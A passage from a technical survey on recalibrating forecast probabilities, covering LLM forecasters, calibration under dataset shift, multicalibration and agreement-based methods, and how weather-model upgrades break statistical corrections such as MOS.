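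For the full system, a single map fitted to all the questions gave most of the gain. The offsets mattered more for the model alone. Some kinds of question, such as whether a swimming record will still stand, nearly always have the same answer, so forecasts close to 0 or 100% are right for them. The single map pulled these forecasts towards the middle.

The index in that version was 100 × (1 − |p − y|), an improper score based on plain distance that rewards forecasters for stating 0 or 100%. Gains on this index therefore exaggerate the value of moving forecasts towards those extremes.

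A later version bases the index on the square root of the average Brier score and reports no statistically clear overall gain from the correction for the main model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The case for source offsets on these data is therefore weaker than it first appeared, though the reasons for using offsets still hold.

Murphy also warns that even the reported calibration results may be too good. He tested the map by leaving out one record at a time and fitting it to all the others. But the same question could appear with several resolution dates, and the 400 questions in the two rounds included only 355 different ones. When he left out a forecast for one date, the fitting data could still include forecasts of the same question for other dates. Murphy concludes that the results do not establish how the map would perform on unseen questions. Leaving out all the records of a question together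 would be stricter, but the outcomes of questions about different shares would still depend on the same market. Fitting on one period and testing on a later one, as the MOS developers did with seasons, comes closer to actual use.

### A calibrator trained on human forecasts

Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model, with about one billion parameters, that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a probability distribution over the chance of the event. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. Because the calibrator uses the question as well as the forecast, it can reorder forecasts, which a map from probability to probability cannot do.

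The calibrator combines five Beta distributions, so it can represent opinions that cluster in separate groups. A Beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). With α = 3 and β = 2, the mean is 60%. With α = 30 and β = 20, it is still 60%, but the curve is much narrower. Both curves give "yes" the same probability, so a single outcome cannot distinguish between them, and outcomes alone provide little information about the width. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. For questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, this is the spread of people's individual probabilities. For Polymarket, it is the spread of prices over time, which measures how much the market moved rather than how much people disagreed.

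Training used 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, and the test used 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4. Its last row is calculated here from the share of test events that happened, about 17%.

| | Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Average of three | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.100 |
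| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.958 | 0.055 |
| Always 17% | 0.141 | 0.500 | 0 |

The stated forecasts were worse than saying 17% every time. Platt scaling, a simple map, fixed that and accounted for most of the total improvement. The calibrator added a little more by improving the ranking, and human forecasts contributed part of that gain. The crowd had a higher ECE than the calibrator but less than half its Brier score, because it was far better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The crowd also had the advantage of being able to follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models' knowledge ended before the test events.

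The calibrator depends on the quality of the human forecasts it learns from. In a smaller set of runs, Dai and colleagues replaced half of those forecasts with random numbers, and the Brier score worsened from 0.126 to 0.144. Lowering every human forecast by ten percentage points did not worsen it, but that is probably because most of the test events did not happen.

On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the simple maps made calibration worse. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. The calibrator lowered the ECE to 0.059, but its Brier score was 0.228, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%.

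### Comparisons with people

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the median of their forecasts scored 0.1110, and the AIA Forecaster's 0.1076 was not significantly better. The superforecasters' medians had not been corrected, so Alur and colleagues tried correcting them. The best slope was 1.72, almost exactly the theoretical value, which suggests that human medians also need to be pushed away from 50%. The AIA Forecaster was still slightly ahead after this correction.

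Market prices were harder to beat. On 322 heavily traded questions, each forecast at five dates, the market scored 0.1106 and the AIA Forecaster 0.1258. A mixture with about two-thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not.

AI systems have improved since then. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap between the best systems and elite human forecasters was closing. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that forecasters are given the market price on the benchmark's market questions, so a system can score well by repeating it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecaster median, reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number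 of tests. Similarly, the later version of Murphy's system beat a baseline of prices and base rates overall, but its lead on market questions alone could have been due to chance.

Metaculus runs contests in which bots and people answer the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot finished 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had 1,130 human entrants. This rank overstates the bot's standing because many people answer only a few questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. An earlier bot ranked 37th of 51 such forecasters in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn. The Cup ranks complete systems, so its rankings don't show how much of a bot's result comes from recalibration rather than from the model and its searching.

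## When the questions differ from the record

A correction map fitted to one set of questions can make confidence estimates worse on others, as Platt scaling did when Dai and colleagues moved to a different prediction market. Statisticians call a difference between the recorded cases and the new ones dataset shift. Whether anyone can correct for it without grading new answers depends on what has changed.

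### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for everything recorded about a question and the model's answer, including the stated confidence. As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Repair without new grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of questions, P(x) | The chance of a right answer for each x, P(y given x) | Reweight the old answers |
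| Label shift | The share of right answers, P(y) | What right and wrong answers look like, P(x given y) | Move all the log-odds by one amount |
| Conditional shift | The chance of a right answer for the same x | Possibly everything else | None |

The example record contains 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 72% were right. Suppose 440 of them were about history and 160 about law, and the model got 80% of the history answers and 50% of the law answers right. A map based on confidence alone turns every 90% into 72%. If half the new answers at that confidence are about law, only 65% will be right. This is a covariate shift, because the mix of subjects has changed while the model's accuracy on each has stayed the same.

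A change in difficulty can have the same effect. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as their age-at-death questions get harder. A coefficient of 0 means confidence falls as much as the best achievable accuracy does, and 1 means it does not fall at all. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. On such questions, a map fitted to easy cases would fail on hard ones for Claude Haiku 3 but would need little change for DeepSeek-R1.

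For an example of label shift, take the whole record of 1,000 answers. The model gave 90% confidence to two-thirds of its right answers and to 48% of its wrong ones. Suppose both shares stay the same on a new set of questions, but only 40% of the answers are right instead of 64.8%. Then the share of right answers at 90% confidence is

0.4 × 0.667 / (0.4 × 0.667 + 0.6 × 0.477) = 48%

By the same calculation, the share at 60% confidence falls from 54% to 30%. This share and the previous one each drop by 1.02 in log-odds, as does the overall share. So only the intercept of a Platt map has to change, and its slope can stay the same.

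A conditional shift occurs if, for example, a new client grades the same legal answers by a stricter standard, so that 30% of the answers given with 90% confidence pass instead of 50%. Reweighting the old grades can't correct for this, because they contain no information about the new standard. A new version of the model can cause the same problem.

The kind of shift also depends on what the record includes. If the record leaves out each question's subject, the move from history to law looks like a conditional shift, because answers with the same confidence are now right less often.

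### Reweighting the old answers

Importance weighting repairs a covariate shift by giving more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones. The weight is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the example, law makes up 27% of the old answers at 90% confidence and 50% of the new ones, so each old law answer gets a weight of 1.875 and each history answer a weight of 0.682. The weighted share of right answers is

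(0.682 × 352 + 1.875 × 80) / 600 = 65%

which is correct for the new mix, although nobody has graded a new answer.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general rule. For any correction map and any score, the expected loss on the new questions is

E_new[loss] = E_old[w(x) · loss]

Multiplying the old share of each x by w(x) gives its new share, and the chance of a right answer for each x is the same in both sets. So the map with the lowest weighted loss on the old answers also has the lowest loss on the new ones.

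The rule works only if the record contains every kind of question that will come up, because no weight can make up for a subject with no answers. Weighting also reduces precision. A weighted record gives about as much precision as (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted answers, which is 469 instead of 600 in the example.

Usually nobody knows the shares, so statisticians train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an old question a probability c of being new, that question's weight is c/(1 − c). For example, a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4.

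### No guarantee without new grades

Reweighting works only if the chance of a right answer for each x has not changed, and ungraded questions cannot show whether it has. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration using only old graded answers and new ungraded ones.

Suppose all the new cases look the same, with one kind of question and one stated confidence. Either 25% or 75% of the answers could be right, with the same old record, new questions and new answers. Any correction method therefore returns the same probability q either way. Its calibration error is |q − 0.25| if 25% are right and |q − 0.75| if 75% are right. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Choosing q = 0.5 makes both exactly 0.25, and any other choice makes one of them larger.

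Without new grades, a method has to rule out one of the two worlds by assumption. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that research on calibration under shift usually makes such assumptions. Its method instead learns a correction from the joint predictions of two models.

A few grades are usually enough to tell the two worlds apart. Someone who grades 16 independent answers and checks whether more or fewer than half are right will identify the correct world about 97% of the time.

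### A test on eight kinds of task

Afrin and Shihab measured how often a correction fitted to one kind of task fails on another. They used eight kinds: school mathematics, multiple-choice exams, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summaries of conversations, computer code, and questions about common misconceptions. A small language model answered 40 items of each kind, and other models judged its answers. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and gave a probability that the small model's answer was correct.

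Each judge's correction could move from any of the eight domains to any of the other seven, which makes 56 transfers per judge. The main test used eight small judges, for 448 transfers. Four somewhat larger judges added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The eight small judges then scored answers from a second small model, which added another 448 and brought the total to 1,176.

In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a map to 24 graded answers from the old domain and tested it on 24 from the new one. They kept the new domain's other 16 answers for corrections that use new grades. These are the results of the main test:

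| Correction | Graded answers used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Reweighted Platt scaling | The same | −0.052 | 34% |
| Label-shift correction | The same | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, pooled | 168 from seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
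| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen relevant grades were only slightly more useful on average than 168 from another domain. The harm rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 18% to 48% for Platt scaling from another domain and 0% to 24% for temperature scaling on new grades. With the second model's answers, the two rates were 24% and 5%.

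The intercept probably explains why Platt scaling worked less well on new domains than temperature scaling, which has no intercept. The intercept carries the old domain's success rate into the new one. In about a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope fell almost to zero, usually because nearly all of the old answers were right or nearly all were wrong. Those fits gave every new answer a probability close to the old domain's success rate.

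Temperature scaling did well partly because the raw probabilities were so bad. Their average Brier score was 0.414. Ignoring the judges and assigning 50% to every answer would have improved it by 0.164, nearly as much as the 0.171 from the best correction in the table. Most of that correction's benefit may therefore have come from pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle.

Results from the better judges are stronger evidence for grading new answers. The four larger judges had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. A Platt map from another domain made 55% of their transfers worse, while one fitted to 16 new grades improved their average score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. A Platt map from another domain raised its score by 0.052, which made it worse than a constant 50%. A map fitted to 16 new grades lowered its score by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. This is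 only one judge, but the pattern makes sense because when probabilities are already fairly accurate, a good correction can improve them less and a wrong one can harm them more.

The study is small despite its 1,176 transfers. Each domain has only 40 items, so the same answers appear in many transfers and each individual result is noisy. Still, temperature scaling on new grades came first or tied for first in all ten random splits of the items. The answers came from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger models make different mistakes. For summaries and misconceptions, the grades depended on overlapping words, and a small language model decided the borderline cases. The judges also saw a reference answer, which a model rating its confidence in its own answer does not have.

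### Why reweighting failed

Reweighting changed nothing, so Afrin and Shihab tested whether their method was at fault. They used the judges' real scores to create an artificial covariate shift in which the true weights were certain to help. The estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. When they instead changed the relationship between score and correctness, no weighting helped.

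The real domains did not meet the other condition, that the record must cover the new questions. The classifier meant to find similar questions compared their words, and it could usually separate the two domains perfectly because a school mathematics problem and a request for computer code share so little vocabulary. No old question resembled the new ones more than the others did, so the old questions all received nearly the same weight, and reweighted Platt scaling gave the same result as ordinary Platt scaling. A measure of similarity based on something other than words, such as difficulty, might find more overlap.

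The correction for label shift made results worse across real domains. It estimates the new share of right answers by expectation–maximisation (EM). Starting from the old share, EM adjusts the probability of each new answer, averages the adjusted probabilities to estimate the new share, and repeats these steps until the estimate settles. The correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 on an artificial label shift, but the differences between real domains were not label shifts.

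*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a situation that suits the method better. A bank's model sorts messages from customers, and after a service outage the share of complaints rises from one in ten to four in ten. If complaints still read the same, the odds that any message is a complaint are six times as high, so a calibrated confidence of 50% should become 86%. Iqbal and colleagues imitated such changes by resampling five sets of graded texts. EM lowered the calibration error of a commercial model called Jev by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other three sets. Recalibration with graded examples from before the change lowered the error far more. Jev was already badly calibrated on those two sets, and EM can only adjust for a change in the shares.

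### The accuracy gap as a warning

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in the old domain and 50% in the new one. This drop is a good reason to distrust the old correction map only if the map's output stays high. Afrin and Shihab show that the average calibration error is at least the difference between the share of right answers and the average corrected confidence. If the corrected confidence still averages 80%, the error is at least 30 percentage points. If it also falls to 50%, the minimum is zero, though there may still be some error.

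A map can also be unsafe when the gap is zero. Suppose a map assigns 25% to half the answers and 75% to the other half, and is perfectly calibrated in the old domain. In the new domain the relationship is reversed, so that 75% of the answers given 25% are right, and 25% of those given 75% are right. The average stated probability and the share of right answers are both still 50%, so the gap is zero, but every stated probability is off by 50 points.

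In the main test, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. With the second model's answers, it was 0.09. For both sets of answers, the raw Brier score on the 16 new grades better predicted how well the corrected probabilities would do.

Measuring the gap also takes graded answers from the new domain. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that rejects a map if the gap is large enough, after allowing for chance, to show that the map is bad. With 16 graded answers, the test never rejected a map, and in simulations with 1,024, it rejected only 13% of the bad ones. It is therefore better to use new graded answers to fit a new correction.

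### Better scores and costlier decisions

A transferred map can improve the Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab considered a user who accepts an answer if its probability is at least 50% and otherwise declines it, incurring a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted to the seven other domains raised the user's expected loss from 0.507 to 0.728. It pushed many probabilities below 50%, so the user accepted 37% of the answers instead of 74%.

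Suppose a group of answers has a raw probability of 95%, but only 60% of them are right, and the transferred map lowers the probability to 45%. The gap from the true rate shrinks from 35 points to 15, which improves the Brier score by 0.10. But a user who should accept anything above 50% now declines the whole group, even though 60% of the answers are right. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, so a user with a fixed threshold needs to test the correction at that threshold.

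### How far a few grades go

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an extreme failure of a confidence signal on new data. The signal, taken from inside a video model, estimates whether the model has seen enough to answer a question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its verdicts on the new data were right 14% of the time with the old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for that data. Temperature scaling could not have produced this improvement, because it never moves a probability across 50%.

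Adjusting the signal with new grades made accuracy slightly worse there when the share of positive cases had not changed, because the adjustment had little to correct and still added sampling error. Finding out whether the share has changed also takes grades.

Recalibration can also combine old and new grades, much as Murphy's map for event forecasts combined different sources of questions. For a language model, the slope could come from a large old record and the intercept from a few dozen new grades. This would suit a label shift, where only the intercept changes, but not a domain where confidence is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

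### Predicting the correction for a new task

If many graded tasks are available, a second model can learn what correction each kind of task needs. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict the temperature for a task that nobody has graded. The network computes a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each question, and the average over all the questions becomes the temperature for the whole task. They trained the network to minimise the log loss on tasks with known answers.

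They tested it on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, each time training on 56 and predicting the temperature for the one left out. These are the average results for Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters:

| Correction | Grades from the new subject | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature from the other 56 subjects | None | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | None | 0.078 | 0.162 |
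| Temperature fitted to the new subject | All | 0.062 | 0.161 |

Pooling the other subjects gave most of the improvement in the Brier score, and Thermometer came close to the result with all the new subject's grades. Thermometer did better than a temperature fitted to the new subject when that subject had fewer than about 30 graded answers.

This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because Thermometer assumes that a question's content is linked to the right temperature in the same way for new tasks as for old ones. That is plausible for 57 subjects in one exam. On 23 more varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Thermometer was not clearly better than the pooled temperature for the same model. Training on more tasks helped, especially going from five to ten. In MIT's *Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers*, Soumya Ghosh, the Thermometer paper's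 senior author, says "we are not quite there yet" about the goal of handling any task.

The network needs the language model's internal representations, which outside users of a commercial model do not have, but those users can still pool grades from many tasks. A developer can also retrain the model itself. Finlay and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. On two of three sets of questions unlike those it had trained on, it had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods compared. Retraining has limits, though. In an unfamiliar area of biology, the model that Igoe and colleagues retrained kept most of its improvement in calibration but none of its improvement in ranking.

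### Calibration within subgroups

A recalibration map that is right on average can be wrong for every subject. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations of mathematical papers. If the two errors cancel, the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated overall.

Multicalibration requires calibration within each group on a chosen list, such as medicine, law and questions about Europe. A question can belong to several groups. In symbols,

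P(y = 1 | p, group) = p

for every stated probability p and every group. One common method starts from an ordinary map and looks for the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the Brier score, measured as its share of all answers times the squared gap between probability and success rate. It replaces the probability there with the observed success rate and then looks for the next-worst combination, until all the remaining errors are small.

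In the record of history and law, the ordinary map gives 72% to all 600 answers. The error is 0.16 × (0.72 − 0.50)² = 0.0077 for law and 0.44 × (0.72 − 0.80)² = 0.0028 for history. The method first changes law to 50% and then history to 80%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.2203 to 0.2097. The new map stays calibrated under any covariate shift that only changes the proportions of the listed groups, such as a change in the mix of history and law.

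The difficulty is choosing groups that matter. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups based on how the model reasoned. They used a second language model to label the reasoning that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote before each answer, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

Results in computer security show why calibrating by topic alone was not enough. After that calibration, the computer security answers with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 76.1% and 74.7% of them right. But when the model had compared several plausible answers in its reasoning, only 17 of 34 answers (50.0%) were right, against 48 of the other 53 (90.6%). With so few answers the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance.

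Fedorova and colleagues compared the resulting Brier scores on four sets of questions:

| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Kinds of reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

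Applying a single recalibration map to all answers gave most of the improvement. On three of the four question sets, the kind of reasoning was more informative than the topic, and recalibrating by the kind of reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics. In every topic that Fedorova and colleagues plotted, answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty were more often wrong. This may be why predictors that used the reasoning transferred fairly well between question sets, although each predictor still did best on the set it was fitted to.

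The method needs graded answers to questions representative of those the model will be used for, with enough answers in each group of questions. If the questions were split into many small groups, the method would mostly fit noise. Users also need to see the model's reasoning.

### Agreement in place of grades

Ungraded new questions are more useful for recalibration if the model answers each one twice. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) records whether the two answers match and treats each match as a correct answer. Suppose the token probabilities give 90% confidence on 200 questions, and the second answer matches the first on 150 of them. Recalibration then lowers 90% confidence to 75%. Isotonic regression fits this correction across all confidence levels, and in later use the model answers each question only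 once.

Two answers provide little information about any one question, but over many questions the share of matches is an unbiased estimate of how often the model's answers agree. Zollo and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and factual questions with nine open models, in 36 combinations. It lowered the average ECE of the token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a version that used real grades. A second version first learns a new confidence score by predicting from the model's internal state whether the answers will match. Its ECE was slightly higher, at about 0.083, but its Brier score was better.

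Anyone who has a sample of the new questions can fit the map to them directly. Zollo and colleagues also tested what happens when the map comes from a different language, a different set of mathematics problems or a different set of factual questions. These are the ECEs:

| | New language | Other mathematics | Other factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no correction | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
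| Map fitted to agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, then map | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers to each new question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The simple map made calibration worse when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. The learned score did better in all three tests, but its Brier score for mathematics was 0.126, almost the same as the 0.127 with no correction.

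A model's answers can also agree with each other and be wrong. A wrong answer that the model always repeats counts as a success every time. The calibration error is at most the gap between corrected confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. More pairs of answers shrink the first gap but not the second, which can't be measured without grades. The last row of the table shows the effect on factual questions, where even 100 answers per question left an ECE of 0.141.

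### Questions that users choose

What people ask a language model depends on what they think it can do, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) treat the mix of questions as dependent on the model.

They compare two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic, and every answer is right. The second model's success at multivariable calculus persuades the user that it can do all mathematics. If the user then asks equally often about all three subjects, a third of the answers are wrong. The second model can do everything the first can and would score higher on a test with a fixed list of questions, but it is right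 less often in use.

To see how people form such beliefs, Vafa and colleagues showed survey participants how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They used nearly 19,000 responses to build a statistical model of people's expectations, which they compared with the actual answers of eight language models. For users who would rely on a language model if they were 50% confident it was right, expectations matched GPT-4's answers best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who require 99% confidence, expectations matched GPT-4's answers worst, at 0.379, because its successes had led people to expect too much. However, the scores at 99% differed little (the best was 0.392), and the language models are now old.

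The mix of questions people ask a model can change even if the model does not. Exam questions make a convenient track record, but they may be easier or harder than the questions people ask. Correcting the model's confidence can also change the mix. If the corrected confidence is low for legal questions, users may take the difficult ones to a lawyer and ask the model only simple ones, for which the corrected confidence is too low. Grading a random sample of users' questions keeps the record close to current use. A record built from complaints would not reflect current use, because users rarely report correct answers.

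## When the model is replaced

A correction can also fail when the questions stay the same but a new model answers them. When Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry first presented the method that became MOS, in 1968, they wrote that for it to be useful, the forecast model "should have undergone little change" over the years of the archive and should still be essentially the same when forecasters use the equations. Dallavalle, who quotes this condition, also reports that the first equations for maximum temperature and for frozen precipitation had biases in tests, and that Glahn and Lowry suspected changes to the model during the archive years had caused them.

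### How a better model can give worse forecasts

A correction fitted to an old model keeps correcting for that model's errors after an upgrade has reduced them. In this invented example, the old model is 3 °C too cold on average, so the correction adds 3 °C. The upgrade reduces the cold bias to 1 °C and makes the random errors slightly smaller.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 3.0 °C too cold | 1.0 °C too cold |
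| Random error (standard deviation) | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Typical error, raw | 3.6 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Typical error with the old correction | 2.0 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Typical error with a refitted correction | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C |

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared random error. The new model is better in every respect, but the old correction makes its forecasts 2 °C too warm. This makes them worse than both the old model's corrected forecasts and the new model's raw ones.

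Probabilities can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, the air turned out humid after 70% of the model's forecasts of humid air, so rain followed 59% of those forecasts. If a better model is right 85% of the time, rain follows 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1, or about 70%, of its forecasts of humid air. The old equation still gives 59%, which is now underconfident.

Suppose an old correction map lowers a language model's stated confidence from 90% to 72%, and a new version of the model is right 88% of the time when it states 90%. The new version's raw confidence is off by two percentage points, but applying the old map would increase the error to 16 points.

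### Running the new model on old dates

The most direct remedy is to run the new model on past dates, starting from the conditions recorded at the time. Meteorologists call these runs reforecasts. Observers have already recorded the weather that followed, so a new correction can be ready as soon as the runs are finished. Vannitsem and colleagues describe reforecasting as the ideal solution, but it takes a great deal of computing. Rerunning a 15-run ensemble for every week of the past twenty years means 15,600 model runs. A weather service could instead use that computing power to run its daily forecasts on a finer grid.

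The American weather service and ECMWF produce hundreds of reforecasts every week, according to *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2020). The extra cases help most with rare events and with forecasts several weeks ahead.

### Blending old and new data

Canada's weather service developed a cheaper method, updateable MOS, which gradually replaces the old model's data with the new model's. The method relies on a convenient property of least squares. In the formula given earlier, a = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, the archive enters only through the totals HᵀH and Hᵀy. The service can store these totals separately for each model version and add them with different weights:

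a = (w₁H₁ᵀH₁ + w₂H₂ᵀH₂)⁻¹(w₁H₁ᵀy₁ + w₂H₂ᵀy₂)

Here 1 stands for the old model and 2 for the new one. The service updated the totals daily for more than 700 places and refitted the equations about once a week. It began to use the new model's data after 30 cases (35 for the chance of precipitation). It had phased out the old data by the time it had about 300 cases from the new model (350 for precipitation).

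In the temperature example, suppose there are 600 old cases and 35 new ones, each new case has a weight of 1.6, and all the weights must add up to 300. The new cases then count as 56 and the old ones share the other 244, about 0.4 each. The blended correction is

(56 × 1 + 244 × 3) / 300 = 2.6 °C

which leaves the new model's forecasts 1.6 °C too warm. With 150 new cases the correction falls to 1.4 °C, and the forecasts are only 0.4 °C too warm.

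A real upgrade in September 2001, which changed how the Canadian model handled the land surface, had a similar effect. The service had run both versions side by side for six weeks, so its equations already included about 35 cases from the new model. Over the next three weeks, at 222 stations, the raw temperature forecasts were too cold and the corrected ones slightly too warm, as expected from equations based mostly on the old model. The corrected forecasts were still better than perfect-prog forecasts for temperature and wind. The two methods differed little for precipitation beyond the first day.

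Other services refit their corrections to a sliding window of recent forecasts. Vannitsem and colleagues note that schemes that adapt over time often perform worse for a while after an upgrade.

### Marking the version

A version flag is a predictor that equals 0 for cases from before an upgrade and 1 for cases after it. In a regression with one other predictor, the equation becomes

Y = a₀ + a₁X + c·v

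where v is the flag. In the temperature example, the fit gives c = −2 °C, which reduces the correction from 3 °C to 1 °C. The whole archive helps to estimate the slope a₁, and only c depends on the new cases alone.

This flag shifts every forecast by the same amount, so it cannot correct for a change in slope. Adding the product v·X as a predictor gives the new model its own slope. But if every coefficient has its own flag, the result is the same as fitting a separate equation to the new data, and the old archive no longer helps.

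### Adjusting the old coefficients

If an upgrade is small and its equations are known, statisticians may be able to calculate its effect on the correction without rerunning the past. Demaeyer and Vannitsem do this for a correction that gives the forecasts the same average and variability as the observed weather:

corrected forecast = α + βy, with β = σₓ/σᵧ and α = x̄ − βȳ

Here x̄ and σₓ are the mean and standard deviation of the observations, and ȳ and σᵧ are those of the model's forecasts. Suppose observed temperatures have a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the old model's forecasts have a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. Then β is 1.25 and α is 0. If the upgrade changes the forecasts' mean to 14 °C and their standard deviation to 4.5 °C, β should be 1.11 and α should be −0.56. With the old coefficients, the new model's corrected forecasts would average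 1.25 × 14 = 17.5 °C, which is 2.5 °C too warm.

The new coefficients therefore require only the changes in the forecasts' mean and standard deviation. Demaeyer and Vannitsem estimate these with response theory, a method from physics for calculating how a small change to a system's equations alters its averages. Let the old model be dy/dt = F(y), and let the upgrade add a small term Ψ(y). The difference δy that the upgrade makes to a forecast then follows, approximately,

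d(δy)/dt = F′(y)·δy + Ψ(y)

The first term describes how the old model amplifies or damps a small difference, and the second adds the effect of the upgrade at each moment. The difference starts at zero because both versions start from the same conditions. Averaging the difference over many forecasts from the old model gives the change in the mean, and a similar calculation gives the change in the variance.

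Demaeyer and Vannitsem tested the method on a simplified two-layer model of the atmosphere, changing the friction and the horizontal temperature gradient. The adjusted coefficients worked well up to four days ahead, after which the correction itself was no longer useful. The method assumes a slight change that can be written as an extra term in the equations, so it would not suit a switch to an entirely different model. It also has little to offer for language models, because outside users cannot see how a commercial model's parameters have changed, and anyone with access to the new version can simply run it.

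### A test at the German weather service

The German weather service's short-range model changed three times in the years that Primo and colleagues studied. In March 2017 it got a new method for estimating starting conditions, in May 2018 it got a finer grid, and in February 2021 a new model, ICON-D2, replaced it. Primo and colleagues used neural networks to forecast the chance of strong wind gusts, mainly those above 25 knots, at 170 stations. They gave the networks a version flag for each model change.

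For forecasts from July 2022 to June 2023, Primo and colleagues trained some networks only on data from the new model (about 83,000 cases each) and others on all data since March 2017 (about 324,000 cases each). The longer record gave slightly better Brier scores, mostly through better resolution. They had found the same for 2020, when they compared training on data from 2010 onwards with training on data from March 2017 onwards. Giving the networks the latest observed gusts mattered more than the length of the record, and clearly improved forecasts for the first few hours.

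In preliminary tests, ensemble MOS did better when fitted only to forecasts made since the last update than when fitted to a longer record with version flags. For the 2020 forecasts, this left an average of 585 cases for each fit. That was probably enough because simple ensemble MOS has only a few coefficients, which 585 cases can estimate fairly well, so older data add little precision and bring in errors from a different model. A neural network has many more values to fit, and it can also learn that an upgrade changed the errors in some kinds of weather but not in others.

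The result for ensemble MOS may not hold everywhere. An earlier study that Primo and colleagues cite found that several years of data spanning model changes were better than a sliding window of recent days. Neither study settles how a long record with version flags compares with reforecasts, which Primo and colleagues suggest testing.

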